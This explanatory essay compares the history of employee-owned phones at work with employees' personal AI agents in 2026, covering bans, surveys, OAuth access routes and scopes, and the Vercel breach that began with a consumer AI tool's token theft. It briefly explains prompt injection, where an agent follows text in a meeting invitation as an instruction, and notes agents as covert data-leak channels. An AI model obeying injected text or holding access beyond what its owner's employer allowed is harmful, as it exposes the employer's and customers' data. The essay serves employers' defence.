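# Security lessons from personal devices for employees' own AI agents at work

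## Personal devices, shadow IT and personal agents: the background

Bring your own device (BYOD) is a policy under which employees use their own phones or computers for work. Employers began writing such policies around 2009, mostly because staff were already reading work email on personal phones. In 2026 employees started to bring personal agents to work. A personal agent is an AI system that an employee chose and controls, and it carries out tasks through the employee's accounts or computer. It might answer work email, move files or post in the company's chat, and the company may not know about it.

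Personal devices and personal agents are both shadow IT until somebody approves them. Shadow IT means any hardware, software or online service that people use for work without the IT department's approval. A personal phone stops being shadow IT once the employer has a policy that covers it. Much of the history of BYOD is about this change, as devices that employees had used without their employer's knowledge came to be allowed under certain conditions. Personal agents are at the start of the same change, and it is not obvious which of the conditions set for devices still make sense for them.

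### From company BlackBerrys to managed apps

In the early 2000s, an office worker with email on a phone usually had a BlackBerry, and the employer usually owned it. The company ran a BlackBerry server that linked the handsets to its mail system. An administrator could use that server to require a password, switch off features or erase a lost handset.

Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and the first Android phone followed in 2008. People bought these phones for themselves and wanted their work mail on them. The internet telephone company BroadVoice had used the phrase "bring your own device" in 2004, as a play on "bring your own bottle". The phrase entered common use in 2009, when Intel noticed how many of its employees were connecting their own phones, tablets and laptops to the corporate network. Adoption was uneven. When the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted a BYOD policy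 in 2012, many of its staff kept their government BlackBerrys, partly because they worried about the bills. In a 2018 survey, 17 percent of enterprises still gave a phone to every employee, 31 percent gave out none and relied on employees' own phones, and 52 percent mixed the two.

The dangers were fairly mundane. An employee could lose a phone, and a stranger could read the mail on it. Someone could resign and keep a phone full of customer files, or sell an old one without erasing it. A child playing on a parent's tablet could send a work document to the wrong person. Malware was also a worry, since the employer no longer chose which apps and websites were used on the device. But in most of these cases, the problem was that a device holding work data was in the wrong hands.

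Companies first responded by rebuilding the BlackBerry arrangement on phones they did not own. Mobile device management (MDM) software lets an employer manage enrolled devices remotely. To enrol, the employee installs a profile or a management app, which gives the employer's server certain rights over the phone. The server can then push settings such as a longer passcode or compulsory encryption, check the phone's operating system version, and send a command to lock or wipe it. The phone's own operating system carries all this out. From 2008, Apple let Microsoft's Exchange mail servers erase iPhones, and in 2010 it opened a fuller management interface to outside vendors. Google added device administration to Android the same year. Companies such as MobileIron and AirWatch sold the server side.

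This worked, but the phone belonged to the employee, and a wipe command could delete family photographs along with the work mail. Employees objected to giving an employer that much power over a private phone, and employers that wiped the phones of departing staff faced questions about legal liability. Some companies gave up on personal phones and instead bought handsets that employees could also use privately.

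Others stopped trying to manage the whole device. In 2013 Apple let employers stop work apps from passing documents to personal ones. In 2015 Google introduced a separate work profile on Android, and in 2019 Apple added a form of enrolment that limits the employer to managing its own apps and accounts. These are versions of the work container, a part of a personal device where the operating system or an app keeps work data separate from personal data. With a container, the employer can use a selective wipe, which remotely deletes work data and work accounts and leaves everything else alone. Some mail and document apps now enforce an employer's rules even if the phone isn't enrolled.

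Over the decade, the employer's control shrank from the whole phone to a few apps. At every stage, the employer still had software on the phone that enforced its rules, because Apple, Google and the app makers chose to build it. BYOD became manageable when the phone makers decided to serve employers as well as the people who bought the phones. It is not yet clear whether the makers of personal agents will do the same, and their first products differ in this respect.

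### What an agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a chatbot, the user types a question, the model writes an answer, and the user decides what to do with it. If the answer is a draft email, the user still has to send it.

An agent puts the same kind of model in a loop and connects it to tools, which are ordinary programs that can read a calendar, search the web, fill in a form or send a message. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described an early product of this type as "choosing from a toolbox of agentic skills" and gave as an example a request to look at the user's calendar and prepare a briefing on coming client meetings from recent news. In outline, such a request runs as follows:

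1. The surrounding software gives the model the user's request together with a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model writes out a call to one of them, here the calendar.
3. The software runs that call with the user's login and adds the result, a list of meetings, to the text in front of the model.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes the next call, perhaps a news search on the first client.
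5. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer in place of another call, or until the software stops to ask the user for approval.

The model writes text, and other software turns that text into actions, such as changing a calendar entry. What an agent can do therefore depends much more on its tools and the logins behind them than on how capable the model is. The results of each step also arrive in the same stream of text as the user's request, so the model may follow a sentence in a meeting invitation as if it were an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection, and it has no exact counterpart from the phone era.

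Agents also work unattended and can start tasks, including business correspondence, that nobody asked for. Meta's agent Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and makes unprompted suggestions. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* treats this behaviour as the difference between a chatbot and something that acts. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that an agent helped an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. It noticed the omission, prepared the invoice without being asked, and waited for his approval before sending it.

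### The products of 2026

OpenClaw, the first personal agent to reach a wide public, runs on the user's own machine. It is free, open-source software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who published the first version in November 2025. On the OpenClaw blog, he described it as a weekend project that began as "WhatsApp Relay". It went through several more names, dropping "Clawd" after Anthropic's lawyers objected, and became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By then it had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users message it through an ordinary chat app. According to United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*, it runs permanently in the background, wakes at regular intervals, reads files, browses the web, sends email and executes commands on the computer. But the language model usually runs on an outside provider's servers, so much of what the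 agent reads leaves the machine.

The large companies' products came out within a few weeks of one another in the late summer of 2026 and run mainly on the vendor's computers. SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August for subscribers to its more expensive plans. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes the Bots as teammates with a cloud computer of their own. They use it to sign in to the user's existing tools and operate them much as a person would, including websites that have no interface for software. A user's Bots shared one computer at launch, but each Bot has its own in the enterprise version, released on 3 September. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) also describes added access, network and audit controls for administrators. The company said that thousands of organisations had adopted the product by then.

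Instinct, an invite-only assistant that people text or call, drew attention in the same month. Zeeb (2026), in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*, identifies its maker as Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco company. Instinct has no launch date comparable to the others, and Heath (2026), in *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing*, wrote on 21 August that it had yet to emerge officially from stealth. Users link an account, such as Google or Apple, and Instinct works through that account's services. Because people reach it by text message, it presumably runs on its maker's servers and not on the phone, though less is public about how it is built than about how its rivals are.

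Meta released its agent Muse in the United States on 8 September, free for most uses. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer in a data centre, which also holds that person's data and credentials. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls this a Muse Secure VM. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the user before sending an email or making a purchase, and shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do.

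These are Meta's descriptions of its own product. Even if they are accurate, the protections are for the person who owns the agent. The user picks the apps, sets the level of access and reads the record, and the launch announcement gives the user's employer no part in any of this. Meta also plans a version that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta itself cannot read the contents. This clearly benefits a private user, but if an employer's customer correspondence ended up on the machine, Meta could not tell the employer what was there, even if it were willing to help.

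OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that each have a cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a Dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, and Riley notes that its connections to the owner's apps are read-only during that time. Actions that could affect accounts or share information go through an automatic review first. OpenAI first released Dots to Pro and Business Premium subscribers. By 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it had extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise.

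These products are already becoming harder to sort into local and hosted, or into consumer and corporate. Muse got a Mac app on 18 September that can read files, notes, calendars and email with the user's permission, and a Dot can work directly on its owner's laptop if the owner allows it. Fried (2026) observed in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that Meta had started with consumers and was moving towards the workplace, with new connections to tools that small businesses use, while OpenAI had started with high-end subscribers.

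The more useful distinction is who controls the agent. A company agent is one that the employer has approved and configured and can administer, so the same product can be a company agent in one account and a personal agent in another. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that members of an Enterprise workspace can each create one Dot unless the administrator opts out. OpenAI has also previewed specialist Dots, which an employer sets up for one defined job and which have their own identity and credentials. An employee who pays for ChatGPT Plus and connects a Dot on that account to their work calendar is using the same software, but the employer's opt-out doesn't apply to it.

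### Where a phone and an agent differ

A phone stores data and carries it around, while an agent also reads the data, decides what to do about it and acts, usually in the employee's name. The damage from a lost phone depends on what was on it and whether the finder can unlock it. An agent with access to a mailbox can do damage even if nothing is lost and nobody breaks in. It can send the wrong attachment to a customer or accept terms that the employee never saw. Phone apps could act on accounts too, and some did so maliciously, but they followed code written in advance, whereas an agent's next step depends on what it has just read. The problem of stored data also remains, since a hosted agent may keep copies of work data on its cloud computer, just as a phone kept them in its memory.

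Personal agents also differ from personal devices in enrolment, but employers can still control some of them. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) says that "BYOD gave IT a device to enroll", while a personal agent "lives on the vendor's computer or blends into the employee's", so the employer cannot register it. The article recommends identity controls as the remedy, and it has an interest in making the older approach look obsolete. Its claim is too strong as a general statement. If OpenClaw is on a company laptop, the employer already manages the machine and can look for the software and remove it. Dots in a company workspace and the enterprise version of Grok Bot come with an administrator's console.

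The claim does hold for the case that should worry employers most, a hosted agent on the employee's private account. Suppose an employee has a fully enrolled phone, encrypted and up to date, with a properly set up work container, and uses it to ask Muse to monitor the work inbox. If the company's mail is also in the cloud, the messages then travel from the mail provider's data centre to Meta's. They need not pass through the phone, so its management software has nothing to inspect or block, and no copy to wipe. The employer still controls its own accounts and the conditions for access to them, whether the employee gave the agent a password or clicked "Allow".

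## Bans, written policies and approved alternatives

An employer that discovers personal agents in its mailboxes can ban them the same day, but the ban's effect depends on whether software enforces it and whether employees have another way to get the work done. Since 2010 employers have tried most combinations of bans, enforcement and alternatives, first with phones and then with chatbots. The published record overrepresents failures, because regulators and journalists write about rules that employees broke, and hardly anyone writes about a ban that employees obeyed.

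### IBM's phones

IBM began letting employees work on their own phones in 2010, according to Techcitement's *IBM Bans Siri, Dropbox, iCloud And More*. In October 2011 Bill Bodin, IBM's chief technology officer for mobility, said the company would admit 100,000 workers' personal devices by the end of the year and another 100,000 during 2012 (Datamation, *IBM Opens Up Smartphone, Tablet Support for its Workers*). By May 2012, 40,000 of IBM's 400,000 employees had a company BlackBerry and 80,000 others were connecting to its systems (Nelson, 2012, *IBM Opened Pandora's Box When It Embraced BYOD*). That looks short of Bodin's plan, though the two counts may not cover the same thing.

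Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from an interview that Jeanette Horan, IBM's chief information officer, gave to MIT's Technology Review that month. IBM had surveyed several hundred employees and found many of them "blissfully unaware" of which apps could be a security risk. Horan had a team decide which apps were safe, and her department disabled the rest on employees' phones, including Dropbox and Apple's iCloud. It also switched off Siri, Apple's voice assistant, because Apple's user agreement allowed Apple to record what people said and send it to its own servers, where IBM feared it might stay (IAPP, 2012). WBUR (2012) reported that Horan called the company "extraordinarily conservative".

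IBM also gave employees substitutes for iCloud and Dropbox. MyMobileHub, which IBM hosted itself, replaced iCloud, according to AppleInsider's *IBM bans Apple's Siri from its internal networks for security*, and an IBM-controlled file-transfer program replaced Dropbox. None of these accounts mentions a substitute for Siri.

IBM's approach is probably the best model from the history of personal devices at work, since it combined a ban, technical enforcement and a replacement. But IBM published no figures on whether employees kept using Dropbox from home computers, where its settings did not apply. The press coverage was also slanted. ITPro Today's *Bring Your Own Device* (2012) objected to Technology Review's talk of "perils" and saw little difference between employees using their own devices and logging in from a home computer, which companies had tolerated for years.

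IBM's objection to Siri is similar to today's objection to hosted agents, because both Siri and hosted agents send employees' words to another company's servers. IBM could switch Siri off because employees used it through phones that IBM had configured, but those phones have no equivalent setting for a hosted agent.

### Business messages on private phones

US securities firms have to keep copies of their business communications, usually for at least three years. The large banks therefore banned employees from discussing business by private text message or WhatsApp. They provided email and chat systems that kept records, but many employees used WhatsApp anyway.

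In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined the bank another $75 million. The firm admitted that employees had sent business messages from personal devices between at least January 2018 and November 2020 and that it had not preserved them. In September 2022 sixteen more firms agreed to pay the SEC $1.1 billion, and the CFTC announced penalties of $710 million on the same day. For those cases, the firms had collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of senior and junior bankers and traders. By early 2025 the two agencies had imposed more than $3 billion in penalties on more than 100 firms.

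The SEC found that managing directors and other supervisors at J.P. Morgan, who were responsible for making others comply, were using private phones themselves. A junior banker whose managing director starts a WhatsApp group will presumably join it. Executives had also weakened earlier attempts to keep personal phones out of the office. IEEE Spectrum's *The Bring-Your-Own-Device Dilemma* notes that IT departments might have dismissed the trend if so many early iPhone users had not been executives.

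The banks had both a ban and an approved alternative, but employees still used WhatsApp, most likely because their clients and colleagues were on it and no internal chat system could change that. Regulators fined the banks anyway, for failing to enforce the ban. The ban did let a bank pass some of the cost on to employees who had broken it. Morgan Stanley reportedly docked their pay, in some cases by more than $1 million. In 2024 the SEC imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had found and reported its own violations.

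The fines are strong evidence that a written rule without checks can fail for years while management does nothing about it. They are a poor guide to how common the practice was across all staff, because investigators looked for it in samples that included the most likely offenders.

### Samsung and ChatGPT

Samsung's engineers had permission to use ChatGPT when they submitted confidential material to it, so the case does not show that bans on AI fail, although it is often cited as proof. The company's semiconductor division gave them that permission in March 2023. Within about twenty days, according to *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026), three engineers had submitted confidential material: proprietary source code, an algorithm for detecting defects, and the transcript of a meeting. They wanted ordinary help, such as fixing a bug or writing up minutes.

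Samsung first responded by capping prompts at 1,024 bytes, roughly a paragraph of English. In May it banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks. It also told employees not to enter company information into such tools on their own devices, where it could not enforce the rule. It said it was preparing internal tools for translation, summaries and programming, and in November it presented its own language model, Gauss.

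The leaks therefore happened while ChatGPT was allowed and nothing checked what the engineers typed. They are evidence against allowing such tools without controls. Samsung has published no later count, so it is unclear whether the ban stopped the leaks, and an engineer could still have used a phone to photograph a screen.

Samsung's engineers also chose what to paste, and many written AI policies depend on that choice. MIT Sloan's *What leaders should know about ‘bring your own AI’* describes an organisation that allows employees to put public information into a chatbot but forbids personal, strategic or proprietary data. Employees can follow that rule because they decide what to include in each prompt. Someone who connects an agent to a mailbox decides only once, and the agent then reads whatever arrives. Rules for agents therefore have to specify which accounts, and perhaps which folders,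 an agent may open, instead of which types of information employees may share.

### Bans on OpenClaw

Technology companies began banning OpenClaw within weeks of its becoming famous. Wired reported in February 2026 that Jason Grad, chief executive of the small internet company Massive, had told his staff in late January to keep it off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. An executive at Meta had told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk their jobs. Naver, Kakao and the marketplace app Karrot, all in South Korea, restricted it in the same weeks.

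The wording of these bans matters more than it did for phones. A ban on installing OpenClaw on a work laptop leaves an employee free to run it on a home computer and connect it to the work mailbox, and it doesn't cover a hosted agent such as Muse. Grad's version covers both cases because it names accounts as well as hardware, but it is harder to check because the employer has to find the agent's access among all the other logins to its systems.

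Employers had good reasons for a ban at the time. Cisco researchers warned in January that such agents "can become covert data-leak channels that bypass traditional data loss ..." (quoted in Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). OpenClaw's developers had also just fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's agent after a single click on a malicious link. An employer that had never tested the software could hardly have judged which installations were safe. A ban also gives an employer time to test the software, as the software company Valere did. Its president banned OpenClaw as soon as an employee recommended it on the company's Slack. About a week later, the company let its research team run the agent on an old computer to look for weaknesses, and gave the team 60 days to find out whether it could make the agent safe enough for business use.

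The argument for a ban is stronger still where the law treats sharing itself as the harm. US health privacy law requires an outside company that handles patient records for a hospital to sign a business associate agreement, and Bello and Hastings note that consumer AI tools generally don't sign one. A nurse who pastes a patient's record into such a tool therefore causes a breach, even if nobody at the vendor reads it. Bello and Hastings also describe a 2026 ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, in which a court held that legal privilege did not protect case strategy a defendant had typed into a consumer AI assistant. In May 2026 a community bank filed a report with the SEC after an employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to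 its data.

In all these cases, a clear prohibition means that employees know what is forbidden and the employer has grounds for discipline. It does much less to resolve the employer's obligations to regulators and customers, as the banks found out.

### How much AI use employees hide

The usual argument against bans is that employees keep using the banned tools and hide it. The largest relevant survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of 48,000 people in 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with KPMG. It found that 58 percent of employees regularly used AI at work. Of the employees asked, 44 percent admitted to using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing that they had used it.

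These figures show that rule-breaking and concealment are common, but not that bans cause either. The survey asked people about their own behaviour at one point in time, and the headline results do not separate employers that forbid AI from those that allow it. Some of the 61 percent may have used an approved tool but preferred their manager to think they had written the report themselves. Similarly, in a 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52 percent of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. Many employees may also have had no rule to break. Canale and Soulis report that, in a 2025 IBM study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, only 37 percent had policies for managing AI or detecting unapproved use.

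Nick van der Meulen of MIT concluded that employees who lose access to AI tools will turn to personal devices, unsanctioned accounts and hidden tools, which leaves the employer with a risk that is harder to detect. He added that offering no tools at all also fails. *Bring Your Own AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the research, in which he and his MIT colleague Barbara Wixom drew on more than 70 data and technology executives from 50 organisations between late 2023 and August 2024.

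This is plausible, and it fits what happened at the banks. But the researchers spoke to executives, who are unlikely to know what employees hide from them, and did not compare firms with and without bans. Their finding is best read as the shared judgement of experienced managers. It also predates personal agents, which are harder to give up once a person has handed over a daily task. Unlike a chatbot on a private phone, these agents also need a standing connection to the work account.

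### A model of prohibition

Bello and Hastings concluded from a quantitative model that prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level. Canale and Soulis cite this in support of the view that prohibition alone does not solve the problem, but the result follows from how the model defines its terms.

The model ranks employers on five levels of maturity. Each level has some number of seven families of technical controls in use, such as data loss prevention, which inspects outgoing content, and secure web gateways, which can block particular sites. One of its main outputs is a "framework gap", the share of the protection in published AI risk frameworks that an employer cannot enforce when the AI account belongs to the employee. The formula is:

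gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven control families in use)

For the starting gap, Bello and Hastings assume that an employer can enforce only a quarter of what the frameworks cover on paper. This gives 0.77. The remaining values follow from the formula:

| Level | Control families in use | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
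| 3. Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

Level 1, a ban with no technical controls, is the model's baseline, and the model includes no way for a ban to reduce the gap. Bello and Hastings varied the enforceable share from 15 to 40 percent, which moved the starting gap between 0.86 and 0.63, but at any share the gap has to shrink as controls are added. They acknowledge that this direction is built into the model's structure, and they call the model directional and not empirical.

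The model also gives no numerical weight to training or approved tools, although the paper discusses both at length. The paper reasonably omits these weights because any figure would be invented. As a result, an employer that banned every AI tool and enforced the ban with three control families would get the same 0.47 as one that used the same three and offered an approved tool. The model illustrates the case for enforcing rules with software, but it can't show whether an employer should ban AI or supply it.

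### Company agents switched on by default

By November 2026, many employers had an approved agent available without having looked for one. OpenAI opened a preview of Dots for Enterprise workspaces on 4 November and switched them on by default on 18 November for every eligible workspace that had not opted out, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026), which tracked changes to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI charges no fee for Enterprise Dots until 14 January 2027, but bills separately for work a Dot passes to other ChatGPT products.

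Under this arrangement, a company agent can count as approved simply because an administrator did not read the notice. OpenAI has been more cautious with some other features. The *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* for September and October 2026 show that public publishing from its website-building tool was off by default, as were new permissions that let websites use members' connected apps. Administrators also had to enable one new model before anyone could use it. An agent that can act in a mailbox seems to deserve at least as much care as a website builder. OpenAI has a commercial reason to get employees used to Dots before billing starts.

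There is still a security argument for the default. An employee with a working Dot in the company's workspace has less reason to connect a private one to the work calendar, and the administrator can manage the company Dot's apps and messaging. Employees can also reach a Dot through text messages, Slack and Teams, where people already talk. The banks' recorded chat systems often lacked this advantage. A securities firm would want to examine the text messaging closely, though, because an employee who discusses a trade with a Dot from a private phone may be creating the kind of record that the SEC fined firms for failing to keep.

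OpenAI also lets employers combine an approved tool with a ban. *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists a network control called Workspace Blocking, which restricts employees to the ChatGPT workspaces their employer allows. Where a company has verified its internet domain, people who have to migrate from a personal workspace get seven days to do so or deactivate it, and they cannot enter the company's workspace until they have. This comes close to IBM's arrangement of 2012, which blocked the outside service and provided an in-house version. It also has the same kind of gap, because a control on the company's network does not cover a phone on mobile data, and Workspace Blocking does not restrict Muse or any other vendor's agent.

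### Do approved tools replace unapproved ones?

Nearly everyone who advises employers recommends offering an approved alternative, but there is little evidence that this stops employees using private tools. The animal health company Zoetis runs an internal app store where employees can apply for licences to AI tools, and it holds office hours twice a week to help people use them. MIT Sloan presents this as good practice and reports that employees' feedback showed which tools were most useful, but it gives no figures for unapproved use before or after Zoetis introduced these measures.

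In the Melbourne survey, 70 percent of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, and 42 percent used tools from their employer. These figures add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent must have used both. For those employees, an approved tool had not fully replaced the public one.

The most encouraging figures come from Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic. In its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026, the share of generative AI users on personal accounts at work fell from 78 to 47 percent over a year, while the share on accounts managed by their employer rose from 25 to 62 percent. The share who switched between the two also rose, from 4 to 9 percent. This pattern is consistent with managed accounts replacing personal ones. But Netskope sells the tools that block personal accounts, and its customers were probably blocking more of them during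 the same year. Its count would also have missed employees who moved to a private phone, so their move would have looked like a decline in personal use.

A convincing test would have a large employer choose at random which departments first get an approved agent, a ban or both, and count unapproved agents in all departments before and after. The employer would need its own login records, plus an anonymous survey to catch what people do on private devices. No employer seems to have published a test like this, for chatbots or for agents.

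A rough, unplanned test may come in January 2027, when OpenAI starts charging for Enterprise Dots and some employers will probably switch them off. If their employees then begin connecting private agents to work accounts, employers who check their own records will see the new permissions.

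## How a personal agent gets into work accounts

There are four common routes for an employee's AI agent to get into a work account. Each gives the agent a different credential, which is the data a service accepts as proof that a request is legitimate. The credential largely determines what the agent can do and whether the agent appears in the employer's logs. Only one of the routes, connecting the agent through a consent screen, adds new permissions to the employer's records.

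| Route | What the employee does | What the agent then uses | How long it works | What the service's logs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant | Clicks "Allow" on a consent screen | Access and refresh tokens | Often indefinitely, if the agent stays in use | The employee's account and the app's name |
| Saved password | Enters a work password in the agent's browser | The password and an open session | Usually until the password changes | A login by the employee |
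| API key | Creates a key and pastes it into the agent | The key | Until the key expires, if it ever does | The employee's key, but often not the software using it |
| Local agent | Installs the agent on a computer | The employee's own files and open sessions | As long as the agent stays on the computer | The employee's usual computer and browser |

The Hacker News also lists a text thread as a separate route into work accounts for agents such as Instinct. But Instinct works through accounts that the user links, so it presumably gets access through an OAuth grant too.

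### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth, the standard behind the "Allow" button, lets one service act on a user's account in another without learning the password. The permission the user gives is called an OAuth grant. Google's developer documentation describes the steps. Suppose an employee's company uses Google Workspace, Google's office suite for organisations, and she wants a hosted agent to summarise her work email every morning.

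1. The agent's vendor has already registered its product with Google. It received a client ID, which is public, and a client secret, which it keeps on its server.
2. The employee clicks "Connect Gmail". The vendor's site sends her browser to a Google address, with the client ID and the requested permissions written into the link.
3. Google asks her to log in, with a second factor if her employer requires one. The vendor never sees her password.
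4. Google shows a consent screen with the agent's name and the permissions it wants, here "View your email messages and settings". She clicks "Allow".
5. Google sends her browser back to the vendor's site with an authorization code. The vendor's server exchanges the code and its client secret for two long strings of characters, an access token and a refresh token.
6. The agent attaches the access token to each request it makes to Gmail. Gmail checks the token and returns the messages.
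7. When the access token expires, the vendor's server sends Google the refresh token and gets a new access token. The employee sees nothing, and the exchange can go on for years.

An access token usually lasts one hour, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. Microsoft's access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default. The refresh token matters much more because it keeps the agent connected after the employee has gone home.

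She proves who she is only once, in step 3. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) points out that signing out of the browser afterwards does not affect the refresh token. Google cancels the token if she withdraws access, if it goes unused for six months, or if it covers Gmail and she changes her password. Unified.to, which sells software for connecting applications, listed the same conditions in April 2026. The six-month limit will not affect an agent that checks the inbox every morning.

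Someone who runs OpenClaw at home may register their own client with Google instead of using a vendor's. While that registration is in "Testing" status, a refresh token for Gmail lasts only seven days. The user then has to authorize the agent again, which is inconvenient but probably gives the employer a small, unintended safeguard.

Microsoft's rules differ, and they could leave an agent connected without the employer realizing. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* gives a default lifetime of 90 days for most apps, but an app gets a new refresh token each time it uses the old one, so an active agent keeps its access. If the employee changes her own password, Microsoft also keeps tokens valid for apps that run on a vendor's server and hold a client secret, as a hosted agent normally would. Changing the password, the usual advice after a suspected break-in, would therefore not disconnect the agent.

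A thief needs the client secret as well as the refresh token to get new access tokens for this kind of app. That protects the employee if the refresh token leaks on its own, but much less if someone breaks into the vendor's servers, where both are likely to be stored.

### Reading mail and sending it

Developers call each permission a scope. Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending. An app with gmail.readonly can view messages and settings, while an app with only gmail.send can send email in the user's name but can't read the inbox. Microsoft 365 makes the same distinction under other names.

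| What the agent may do | Gmail | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Send mail without reading any | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| Read mail and write drafts, but not send | No such scope | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Read and send mail | gmail.modify | Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send |

Microsoft 365 and Gmail differ in whether an app can be allowed to write drafts without also being allowed to send them, and this difference matters most for agents. A careful employee might want an agent that drafts replies and leaves them for her to check and send. Microsoft 365 can enforce this with the Mail.ReadWrite permission, which lets an app create, change and delete messages. The administrator Tobias Asböck reproduces the permission's consent-screen description in Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026), and it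 ends with "Does not include permission to send mail." Gmail's scope for drafts, gmail.compose, also covers sending. If an agent with that scope is supposed to ask before it sends, only its vendor's software makes it ask, and Gmail would accept the message whether or not the employee had approved it.

Even read-only access to an inbox may let someone get into other accounts, because many services send password-reset links and login codes by email. An employee also can't limit gmail.readonly or Mail.Read to one folder or one client, since both permissions give access to the whole mailbox. A company that wants an agent to see only certain folders would have to enforce that rule some other way.

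Google puts the gmail.readonly permission in its strictest category, "restricted", and gmail.send one level below. A vendor that stores restricted data on its servers must undergo a security assessment. The assessment should exclude careless vendors, but it doesn't establish whether an employer wants its email on that vendor's servers.

### What employees can approve by default

In Google Workspace, an employee can normally approve an agent without asking anyone. Google's default for apps the administrator has not reviewed is "Allow users to access any third-party apps", and such an app can request any data the administrator has not restricted. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* says Google blocks unreviewed apps by default, but it seems to describe organisations that have already turned restrictions on.

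For tighter control, an administrator can restrict the scopes Google calls high-risk, including gmail.readonly and gmail.send, and then approve agents one at a time. This also cuts off any unapproved apps that employees have already connected. Under the default setting, the console still lists each connected app with its scopes and number of users. The app typically appears there 24 to 48 hours after the employee clicks "Allow", which is long enough for an agent to copy a large mailbox.

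Microsoft has tightened its default limits on the permissions employees can grant to apps in stages. In August 2025 it began requiring an administrator's approval for apps that request access to every file an employee can open. In November it extended the requirement to mail, calendars, Teams chats and online meetings. Microsoft (2026) announced a further extension to contacts, people lists and tasks, to be completed by early July 2026. Asböck counts 36 permissions that employees can no longer approve themselves.

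The new default leaves some openings:

- It applies only to employers that let Microsoft manage their consent settings. Those with their own policy keep whatever it allows.
- Employees who had already approved an app can go on using it, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025). An agent that got into a mailbox in September 2025 may still be there.
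- The list of blocked permissions in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* doesn't include Mail.Send. An employee can apparently still approve an app that sends mail in her name, provided it doesn't ask to read any.
- Employees can still approve six popular mail programs, among them Apple Mail and Thunderbird. *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, showed all six still on the list in late August. A local agent could then read the mail that Thunderbird has downloaded, without any grant of its own.

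An employee can connect a typical agent to her work inbox without anyone's permission if her company uses Google's default settings, but she needs an administrator's approval if it uses Microsoft's. Microsoft's arrangement is the closest thing agents have to device enrolment, since someone at the company has to approve each app before it can access work data.

The block may also push employees towards worse ways of connecting an agent. Unless the administrator has set up a process for requests, a blocked employee can't ask for approval, and she may instead type her password into the agent's browser, which takes a minute.

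### The Vercel breach

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, disclosed a breach in April 2026 that began with an OAuth grant to an AI product. The product, Context AI Office Suite from the startup Context.ai, was a consumer service whose AI agents made documents and presentations and could act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a customer. The product can reasonably be called a personal agent, although Vercel calls it a "third-party AI tool".

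Trend Micro, a security company, traces the attack to a malware infection at Context.ai around February 2026. Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud servers in March, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker read customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain API keys and database passwords. Customers could mark these variables as "sensitive" to prevent anyone from reading them back, and the attacker got ones that they had not marked. Vercel says this affected a limited subset of customers, plus a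 small number of accounts that it found later. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

The bulletin does not explain how the attacker got from the employee's Google account to the Vercel account. If the attacker could read the employee's mailbox, one obvious way would be to use a login code or reset link sent there.

The two companies stress different causes. Vercel says the incident "originated with a compromise of Context.ai", while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Each has an interest in its own version, and both are probably right. Google's default setting alone would have allowed the grant.

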